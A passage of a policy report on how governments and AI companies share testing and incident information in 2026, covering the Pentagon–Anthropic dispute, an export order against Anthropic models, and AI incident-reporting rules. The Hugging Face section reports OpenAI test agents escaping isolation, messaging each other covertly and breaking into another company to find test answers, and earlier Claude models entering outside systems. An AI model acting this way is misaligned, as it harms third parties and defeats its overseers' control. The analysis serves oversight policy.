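NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. NSM-25 made the US AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The NSA and the Energy Department were to carry out classified tests of hacking ability and nuclear knowledge. If any agency found that a model could seriously endanger public safety, the institute was the main channel for telling the developer and recommending what to do.

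Trump's memorandum doesn't mention CAISI, and the Commerce Secretary isn't among the 15 officials it addresses. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the NSA, described the change as bringing testing "in-house". The security agencies can set their own standards for the systems they buy and write those standards into contracts. In the same article, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change in the policy as a whole.

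CAISI still has its civilian role. In May NIST described it as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, under the Commerce Secretary's direction. A company may deal with CAISI about general testing, the NSA about a covered model, and the AI Security Center about spies trying to steal its technology. Large companies can probably manage that. The loss of a clear instruction about who tells companies what testers find may matter more. If military testers find a dangerous ability in Gemini, they can still tell Google, but Trump's memorandum doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

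### Incident reports and the September accord

On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape control. They defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take, and a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the definition excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take, for example through instructions planted in a document.

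Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Such a case would count as a control incident if nobody had told the model to do it. It would probably have been a near miss if a monitor had caught the model leaving the test environment. But if a model invented supply figures for an Army unit, that would probably be neither, because the model wouldn't have gone beyond its task.

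NIST, the NSA and CISA ask companies to share control incidents and near misses with both CAISI and the NSA's AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. They also want companies to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Reporting to both bodies should help, since the NSA can warn military users while CAISI deals with civilian ones. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test agents. Military units that use agents could also follow it, but don't have to.

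Two weeks earlier, on September 29, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA had made broader promises when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the accord calls for four layers of control at each company. In the first, controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks again. Independent board members receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

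The accord could produce much safety information, but it sends the audit reports to the company's board, not to CAISI or the Pentagon. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. The Associated Press reported that the administration hadn't explained how it would check whether companies kept their promises.

### Coverage, secrecy and the focus on hacking

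The Congressional Research Service warned that voluntary testing would leave gaps if major developers refused to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that companies might stay away because officials may ask probing questions about how they build and train their models. Meta and NVIDIA, for instance, signed the September accord, but neither is among the five companies with the CAISI agreements described here.

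One reply is that few companies build frontier models, and those five include most of the leading American ones. They also want government contracts, so they have a reason to cooperate even without a legal duty. This is a fairly strong argument that companies will hand over their models, but a weaker one that they will share bad news, which could lose them those same contracts.

It is harder to defend all of the secrecy. Liu mainly objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. She proposes that nonprofit research centres that work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. But several of the centres depend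 on the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of companies like OpenAI.

The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, even when they contain no secrets. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that makes AI tests, says that models can learn widely distributed tests, which then stop being a reliable measure. This doesn't justify hiding the number of models the government has tested or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

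The other complaint is that the June order concentrates on hacking. The Congressional Research Service saw this as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to protecting systems from attack. Hacking was a reasonable place to start, because Mythos had just shown how good models were becoming at it. CAISI and the NNSA also work on other dangers. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with CAISI and tested on about 30 models. The models often identified that a question could have a harmful use but still answered it.

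Tests like these check whether a model could help an enemy or a criminal, but they don't cover ordinary mistakes, such as an agent misreading a maintenance record and sending a helicopter back into service.

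## What happened when these arrangements came under strain in 2026?

Three events in 2026 strained the voluntary channels, which are easiest to use when companies and the government trust each other and nothing urgent is happening. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of Claude, the Commerce Department issued an order that took two of Anthropic's newest models offline, and agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

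### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. In late 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. The fullest account is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

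Anthropic's objections were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It might also collect more about Americans than its user intended if used for surveillance. Amodei wrote in January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. Anthropic was in a good position to have this safety information, but the Pentagon received it as a condition in a contract negotiation, where an official could easily take it for bargaining.

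The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the military could call the company in real time to request an exception, which would be little use to an officer under attack. He also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer argued that commanders can't be sure what they will be able to do when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

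On February 24 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the label and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The narrower formal notice, which arrived on March 4, shut Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems.

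### The court cases

The Pentagon had used two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which came to opposite conclusions.

In California, Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By the time of the August ruling, the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude on military systems. It accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

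In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk, the court reasoned that financial harm to one company weighed less than having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the military considered authorised. The company could train the refusal into the model before delivering it, so this argument applies even if Anthropic has no access to military networks. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them legally irrelevant.

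In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies can still buy it.

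The appeals court's reasoning could make companies less open about their safeguards. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the court's majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it does so. Other suppliers' lawyers may now prefer to give the Pentagon a vaguer description of their models' safeguards.

### Whether safety testing continued

Some joint work stopped in early March, when the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The agency also told its own teams to pause work that used Claude. It had helped Anthropic build its filter for dangerous nuclear questions, and Anthropic can't keep the filter up to date without its help. It is unclear whether these steps affected the filter. Lin's March injunction suspended the ban but left agencies free to make any lawful choice they could have made before February 27.

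Testing of new models continued, and CAISI renegotiated its testing agreement with Anthropic in the spring of 2026. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos before giving it to anyone outside the company, and Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun using it around April. So part of the defence department was apparently working with a company that the defence secretary had called a security risk.

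Less information seems to have reached Anthropic from military use, even before the dispute. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic's role was to respond to their feedback and requests. The military edition gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The company told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that, outside the negotiations over restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Anthropic offered this as evidence that its customers were satisfied, but after almost two years of use, it could also mean that nobody was telling the company about failures.

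One complaint did reach Anthropic. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. People have an obvious reason to report a refusal because it stops them from working, but an officer who receives a plausible wrong answer may never notice that there is anything to report.

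### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

The White House memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires security agencies to prevent unapproved changes and to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system the military depends on. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argued that Biden's policy had made the military dependent on single suppliers and left troops exposed.

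The rule makes sense for a commander who can't lose access to a model during an operation. But a company that found a dangerous fault could withdraw only the public version on its own. For the military version, it would need a contact who has the authority to switch the system off.

The memorandum also requires the heads of security agencies to end contracts and subcontracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It doesn't specify how many refusals would trigger this requirement.

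Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, for reasons that include testing and sharing threat intelligence. This at least allows for cases where the government needs to test a company's models, or hear from the company about foreign hackers, after it has stopped buying from it. But the memorandum doesn't require agencies to grant exceptions, and an agency head must personally report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. A cautious official might not want to draw the White House's attention in this way. CAISI's testing agreements are probably unaffected, since they aren't contracts to supply a security agency.

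A fixed procedure probably wouldn't have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The law used in the California case already required Hegseth to consult procurement officials, put his reasons in writing, consider milder measures and notify Congress. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors, and Lin held that they mattered. The appeals court, applying the other law, called the shortfalls harmless because hearing from Anthropic first wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA. The appeals judges were probably right, because each side knew what the other wanted and they disagreed about who should decide.

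Safety testing and threat reports didn't depend on the answer, so a law could still have protected them by keeping them separate from purchasing. The nuclear specialists would then have had no reason to stop. Candour would be harder to protect, because Hegseth had compared Anthropic unfavourably with suppliers that never raised such concerns, and other companies that want military contracts will have noticed.

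### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to stop providing Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 to anyone abroad and to foreign nationals in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic would need a licence to resume.

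Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown, but Anthropic said it needed one to be sure of complying. It presumably had no quick way to check its customers' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they needed such checks.

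Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The fear was plausible, since Chinese state-sponsored hackers had already used Claude for espionage in 2025.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and that officials had described a jailbreak to the company only orally. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Defenders make requests like this every day, though attackers can make them too. Anthropic found a report that it believed was behind the order and concluded that other public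 models could do the same things.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government may still have had secret intelligence about the model's users, which neither Anthropic nor the signatories could have judged.

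It isn't clear how much the officials behind the order knew about earlier tests. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable's safeguards before its release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release. Anthropic didn't name any American agency, but CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, probably took part. Commerce also sent the order, so it may have employed some of the people who knew the safeguards best.

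There is little sign that these testers exchanged information with Lutnick's office before he acted. Detailed talks with Anthropic seem to have come afterwards. The company's technical staff met officials almost every day from June 12, and on June 15 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined a meeting at the Commerce Department. The government wanted assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States. Fable 5 seems to have been available again by early August, when *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, linked to his previous post, about making a game with the model.

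The voluntary testing framework wouldn't have prevented this, because it wasn't finished and Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law instead. An export control specialist told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Others doubted that it applied, because customers use the models over the internet and the export rules don't cover remote access.

A fixed procedure would probably have helped more here than in the Pentagon dispute, because testers could have checked much of what was in dispute. CAISI could have tried the same request on Fable 5 and on rival models, perhaps within a day. If the rival models found the same flaws, the case for singling out Fable would have looked weak. If they didn't, Anthropic would have had a written description to work from. As it was, the ban on foreign employees may have kept some of Anthropic's engineers from using the model they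 needed to fix.

This would have caused a delay, which could matter if a foreign intelligence service was already using the model. One solution would be to let the government suspend a model immediately but require it to give the developer written evidence within, say, two days. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk much the same, but thought this order did not meet that standard.

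### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Willison used OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference, to piece together what the company knew. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a series of updates from OpenAI (2026) cover most of the other details.

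| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | How |
|---|---|---|
| July 4 | The maker of Artifactory, software on OpenAI's test system | OpenAI reported a flaw that its agents had used |
| By July 16 | Law enforcement | Hugging Face reported a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| July 16 | The public, including rival companies | Hugging Face published an account |
| July 20 | OpenAI, that its own agents were responsible | It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials |
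| July 21 | The public | OpenAI admitted responsibility |
| By July 23 | Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser | A briefing |
| By July 28 | Owners of other online services the agents had entered | OpenAI was contacting them directly |

OpenAI discovered almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. On July 16, after reading about the attack, it asked Hugging Face whether it was affected. Four days later it contacted the company again because its own investigation had found stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

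Accounts differ on how soon OpenAI noticed that something was wrong. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company noticed only after somebody notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI said its own security team discovered the unusual activity. It also told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them, according to Smith, in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. Both versions could be largely true, because OpenAI had found its agents attacking its own systems by July 4 but connected them to the Hugging Face hack only on July 20.

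Law enforcement learned of the Hugging Face break-in too late to prevent any of it. Reuters dated the break-in to July 11–13, and Hugging Face had stopped it before publishing its account. OpenAI's July updates mention telling Hugging Face, the software maker and the owners of other services, but no government agency. OpenAI may have told CAISI or the NSA privately, and somebody briefed Kratsios. The Pentagon, an OpenAI customer, had a direct interest. In September Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

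On July 16, Hugging Face explained how the attacker had got in through a malicious dataset, so rival companies that processed outsiders' data could check for similar weaknesses. But it couldn't say whose model was responsible, so a rival running its own hacking tests had no particular reason to look at them until OpenAI's admission on July 21. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that other AI executives were still asking OpenAI for details. The companies may have exchanged more in private through the Frontier Model Forum.

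Hugging Face also had trouble using commercial AI models to analyse the attack. Their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face used a freely available model on its own computers instead and told the companies concerned about the problem. OpenAI later gave it access to models through a programme for trusted security teams.

Although there was no legal duty specific to AI incidents, a good deal of information came out fairly quickly. OpenAI admitted responsibility the day after it discovered its role, explained the attack at Black Hat about two weeks later, and published a longer report on August 26. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation the same day. But Hugging Face had already gone to the police and was examining a detailed record of the attack, so OpenAI might not have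 been able to keep quiet for long. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do if nobody else knew about an incident.

Members of Congress were less satisfied with the voluntary answers. OpenAI answered one group by pointing to material it had already published, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office. Senator Josh Hawley complained that the company had redacted many important details, and sent it 16 questions. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported that OpenAI now wants Congress to adopt national safety requirements, including incident-reporting rules.

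A reporting deadline might have helped if it had applied from July 4. By then OpenAI knew that its agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in its systems and were leaving each other messages. It cancelled the credentials they had used, deleted the messages and repaired the flaw. With a three-day deadline, the government would have received a report by July 7. The agents found a new way to communicate on July 8 and began breaking into Hugging Face on July 11. If an official had asked in those few days whether the tests were still running and who was watching them, OpenAI might have stopped the tests, but it could also have replied, sincerely, that it had fixed the problem.

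OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack, so no deadline could have made it warn Hugging Face. A central office with both companies' reports might have connected them on July 16, when Hugging Face published its account, instead of July 20. That would still have been too late to help Hugging Face, but the owners of the other services could have heard sooner.

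## How do Britain, the European Union and China connect military and civilian AI work?

Nobody has publicly described an office in Britain, the European Union or China that collects AI failures from both the armed forces and companies. Each has built something different, with the most evidence available for Britain, less for the European Union and the least for China.

| | Britain | European Union | China |
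|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests advanced models? | Companies, and the AI Security Institute by agreement | Companies, by law; the EU's AI Office can also run tests | Companies, with checks by the internet regulator before public release |
| Do defence bodies see the results? | Yes, at least some | The law doesn't require it | Unknown |
| Do military systems face the same duties? | No, the Ministry of Defence has its own directive | No, if the use is purely military | Not under the rules for public AI services |
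| Does anyone pool incidents from both sides? | No public mechanism | Civilian reports only | Unknown |

### The British institute and its security partners

Britain set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 as a civilian government body. Its then director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. Its staff worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological weapons and found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks.

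The institute has closer public ties to defence than most bodies of its kind. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's scientists work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, to assess models' dual-use scientific abilities. CAISI borrows specialists from other agencies in much the same way.

The AI Security Institute works on hacking risks with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. They start with attacks that could do serious harm and work out which skills a model would need to carry them out. The institute then tests models for those skills with more than 80 automated tasks, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. Automated tests are quick but tend to underestimate what a skilled attacker could get from a model, so teams of hacking and AI specialists also test models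 by hand.

The institute lists the US government and Britain's national security agencies among the main recipients of its findings, and it tells developers about the weaknesses it discovers. It doesn't publish all its methods, and its agenda leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science. Outsiders therefore don't know how many results the security agencies receive or how soon they receive them.

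Britain also has a Laboratory for AI Security Research, launched in November 2024. Its partners include GCHQ, the defence laboratory, the AI Security Institute, two universities and the company Plexal. Sims, writing in Security Matters magazine, reported that the government put in an initial £8.22 million and invited companies to add more. The laboratory gives intelligence staff, defence scientists and academics a reason to work on the same problems, which should make it easier for them to contact each other later. But it is a research partnership, and its published description does not give it a role in receiving reports of failures.

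Companies take part in the institute's testing voluntarily. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), signed by Britain's technology department (DSIT), raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute, and of work on defence and security. OpenAI could therefore discuss its models' faults and its hopes of selling to the government under one agreement, a combination that caused trouble between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The memorandum offers a little protection, since it has no bearing on later purchasing decisions. It is not legally binding.

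### Incidents in Britain

Britain is better at testing models than at learning what happens once people use them. In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked how the institute systematically receives information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AI, described the institute's tests and its work with companies but named no mechanism for receiving such reports. After the Hugging Face break-in, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

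On October 12 Narayan announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and a government department will also develop ways to contain agents that go wrong. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that incident reporting was only under consideration and might apply just to operators of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies. These operators can report that an agent attacked them, but often only the agent's developer can find out why.

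The bill requires organisations that run essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The government has promised a review of whether its own services should come under the same rules. It hasn't said whether that review will cover the armed forces.

Britain has separate rules for military AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive for all defence projects that include AI, and parts of it are compulsory for staff. Senior officers are responsible for carrying it out in their own parts of the ministry. The cover note describes it as in many ways an ideal end state, because many of the tools needed to follow it were still in development. Teams that can't comply yet are supposed to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

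On paper, this is stricter than the institute's voluntary agreements with companies. But the ministry supervises itself, as the Soviet weapons ministry did with its reactors until 1984, and civilian developers have no obvious way to learn what the ministry's checks find.

### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates legal duties to report incidents, but Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the main reasons: national security is each member state's responsibility, and international law is better suited to governing military AI, especially where it involves lethal force.

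The exemption depends on how people use a system, so the Act can start or stop applying to the same program. Suppose a French company makes a program that finds people in drone footage and sells it only to the army. The Act doesn't apply at first, but it does if the army lends the program to a rescue service after a flood, even temporarily. The rescue service must then make sure the program complies, which could be difficult if the army has classified the test records.

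If the company sells the program to both customers from the start, the company must comply with the Act, but the army's use remains exempt. The Act also doesn't cover the army's military use of a program made for rescue services, whether or not the program is changed.

These distinctions affect which incidents must be reported. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone may have died as a result. If the drone program counts as high-risk and the rescue service's copy misses a survivor who then dies, the company has to report it, but the Act doesn't require anyone to report it if the same fault makes the army's copy miss a civilian before an air strike.

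Under the Act, a provider that learns its high-risk civilian system presents a risk must investigate and inform the authorities, whoever discovered the problem. If the army told the company about the fault, this could lead to a repair across Europe, but the Act does not require the army to tell it. There is little experience of these rules yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them by more than a year.

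Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by red-teaming, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. These duties apply to the model, while the Act's military exemption applies to systems that people build with it. OpenAI must therefore test a model it offers in Europe even if an army also uses it. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have to report a failure inside the army's system, and in many cases it would never hear of one. The Act also does not require the AI Office to send its findings to defence ministries.

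One argument for the exemption is that armies already have their own procedures for testing equipment. Another is that a civilian regulator can't easily handle reports full of secrets. But these arguments better support keeping military reports away from the regulator than sending no reports at all. Governments could require their armies to tell suppliers about faults in shared models without putting any weapon under the AI Act.

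### Military-civil fusion in China

China's leaders want military and civilian developers to work together much more closely. Military-civil fusion is the Communist Party's policy of developing technology, infrastructure and skills for the economy and the armed forces at the same time. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 the party created a central commission, led by Xi, to coordinate the policy across ministries, companies and the army. That July, the government's AI plan called for military and civilian users to share advances with each other.

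In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai thought military-civil fusion was still more of an ambition than an achievement, and that China was partly trying to catch up with the ties American companies already had with the Pentagon. They disagreed with American officials, who have sometimes talked as if the policy gives the Chinese army everything a Chinese company knows.

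*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related Chinese military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes with long-standing military ties were still the leading suppliers. But most of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that declared no state ownership, many of them founded after 2010. The military seems to be reaching well beyond its traditional suppliers, as the military-civil fusion policy intended. The notices were public, so they probably leave out the most secret work, and they don't show how well any of the products worked.

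Some military users may not need a contract with the developer. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen army tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. If an army unit runs a downloaded copy on its own computers, DeepSeek gets no logs and may not even know that the unit is using its model. Even if companies and the army had close relations, the developer would learn what went wrong only if the unit chose to report it.

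Little is known about how much safety information Chinese companies share with the army. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company usually has to assess its safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Much of this process concerns political content. The 2023 rules on generative AI don't cover systems that aren't offered to the public, so they wouldn't apply to one that only the army uses. The regulator may pass some findings to military testers, but there is no good public evidence either way.

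The evidence is firmer for ordinary software flaws. Since 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that these reports reach bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency that runs hacking operations. A legal duty can thus get information to a government quickly, but a company might dread it because the agency could use a flaw before the company has repaired it.

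Even less is known about what the Chinese army tells companies. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of journal articles by Chinese defence specialists, who worried about unreliable models, poor data and inadequate testing. Chinese military researchers therefore discuss these problems openly, at least in general terms. But the articles can't show whether the army tells suppliers when and how a particular model failed, which they need to know to repair it. The army may do so privately, and foreign researchers would be unlikely to find out.

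### Sharing between national institutes

Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China isn't a member. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare ways of testing models and have run joint exercises, for example to test how well safeguards work in different languages. Defence testers could use the same methods, but the network has no public role in handling military incidents.

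Some members have also made bilateral agreements. Britain and the United States signed one in 2024 that covered information sharing and staff exchanges, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes a similar agreement with Britain, under which the two countries aim to share information about new capabilities, risks and good testing practice. The British institute could pass on what it learns to Britain's defence laboratory, since the two already work together. A smaller country whose institute has no defence partner would have to build that link itself.

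International diplomacy tends to treat military and civilian AI separately. In *Addressing the risks that civilian AI poses to international peace and security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) point out that negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out how people could turn civilian AI into weapons, because military uses were beyond its scope. The main talks on military AI have concentrated on systems developed for armed forces, so a commercial model that an army adapts can be left out of both. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink recommend that international organisations help countries pool their resources for testing AI.

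Britain's early access to American models proved fragile in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute first. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked both companies to withhold further models from the British until American officials had tested them. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The institute had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either the policy had exceptions or American officials had finished their own tests in time.

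By October 12 the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Narayan didn't identify all of them. He said he was confident that the testing would continue but warned against assuming that access to another country's technology is permanent, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In January he had told Parliament that the government doesn't give a running commentary on what it tests, so a future loss of access might not become public quickly.

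The interruption was short, but if the British armed forces had been about to adopt one of these models, they would have had to rely on tests by American agencies such as CAISI or on the developer's own account. Britain could pass a law requiring tests before anyone sells a model in the country, but it couldn't stop the American government from telling an American company not to share an unreleased model abroad.

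### The proposed Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international AI agreement that would include disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

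The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute told Burnham in a letter that the standards would be voluntary, according to Inc. Russia. It also warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and that some models may never go on sale. Governments that wait for a public release could therefore learn about a dangerous ability long after the developer does.

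Quick disclosure would help armed forces as well as civilians. If OpenAI had told several governments in early July that its agents were exploiting an unknown software flaw, defence ministries could have looked for the same flaw in their own systems. But Downing Street didn't mention military AI in its announcement, and it asked for reports from developers, which wouldn't cover failures that only an army can see.

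The United States may not sign even this. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. China belongs to the G20 too, and neither government is likely to tell the other how its military models fail. Burnham would have a better chance of getting allies to make a narrower promise. An army that found a fault in a commercial model would tell the developer about it, but not where or why it was using the model. The developer could then warn its other customers without revealing which army found the fault.

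## How well have formal coordinating bodies worked in other dual-use fields?

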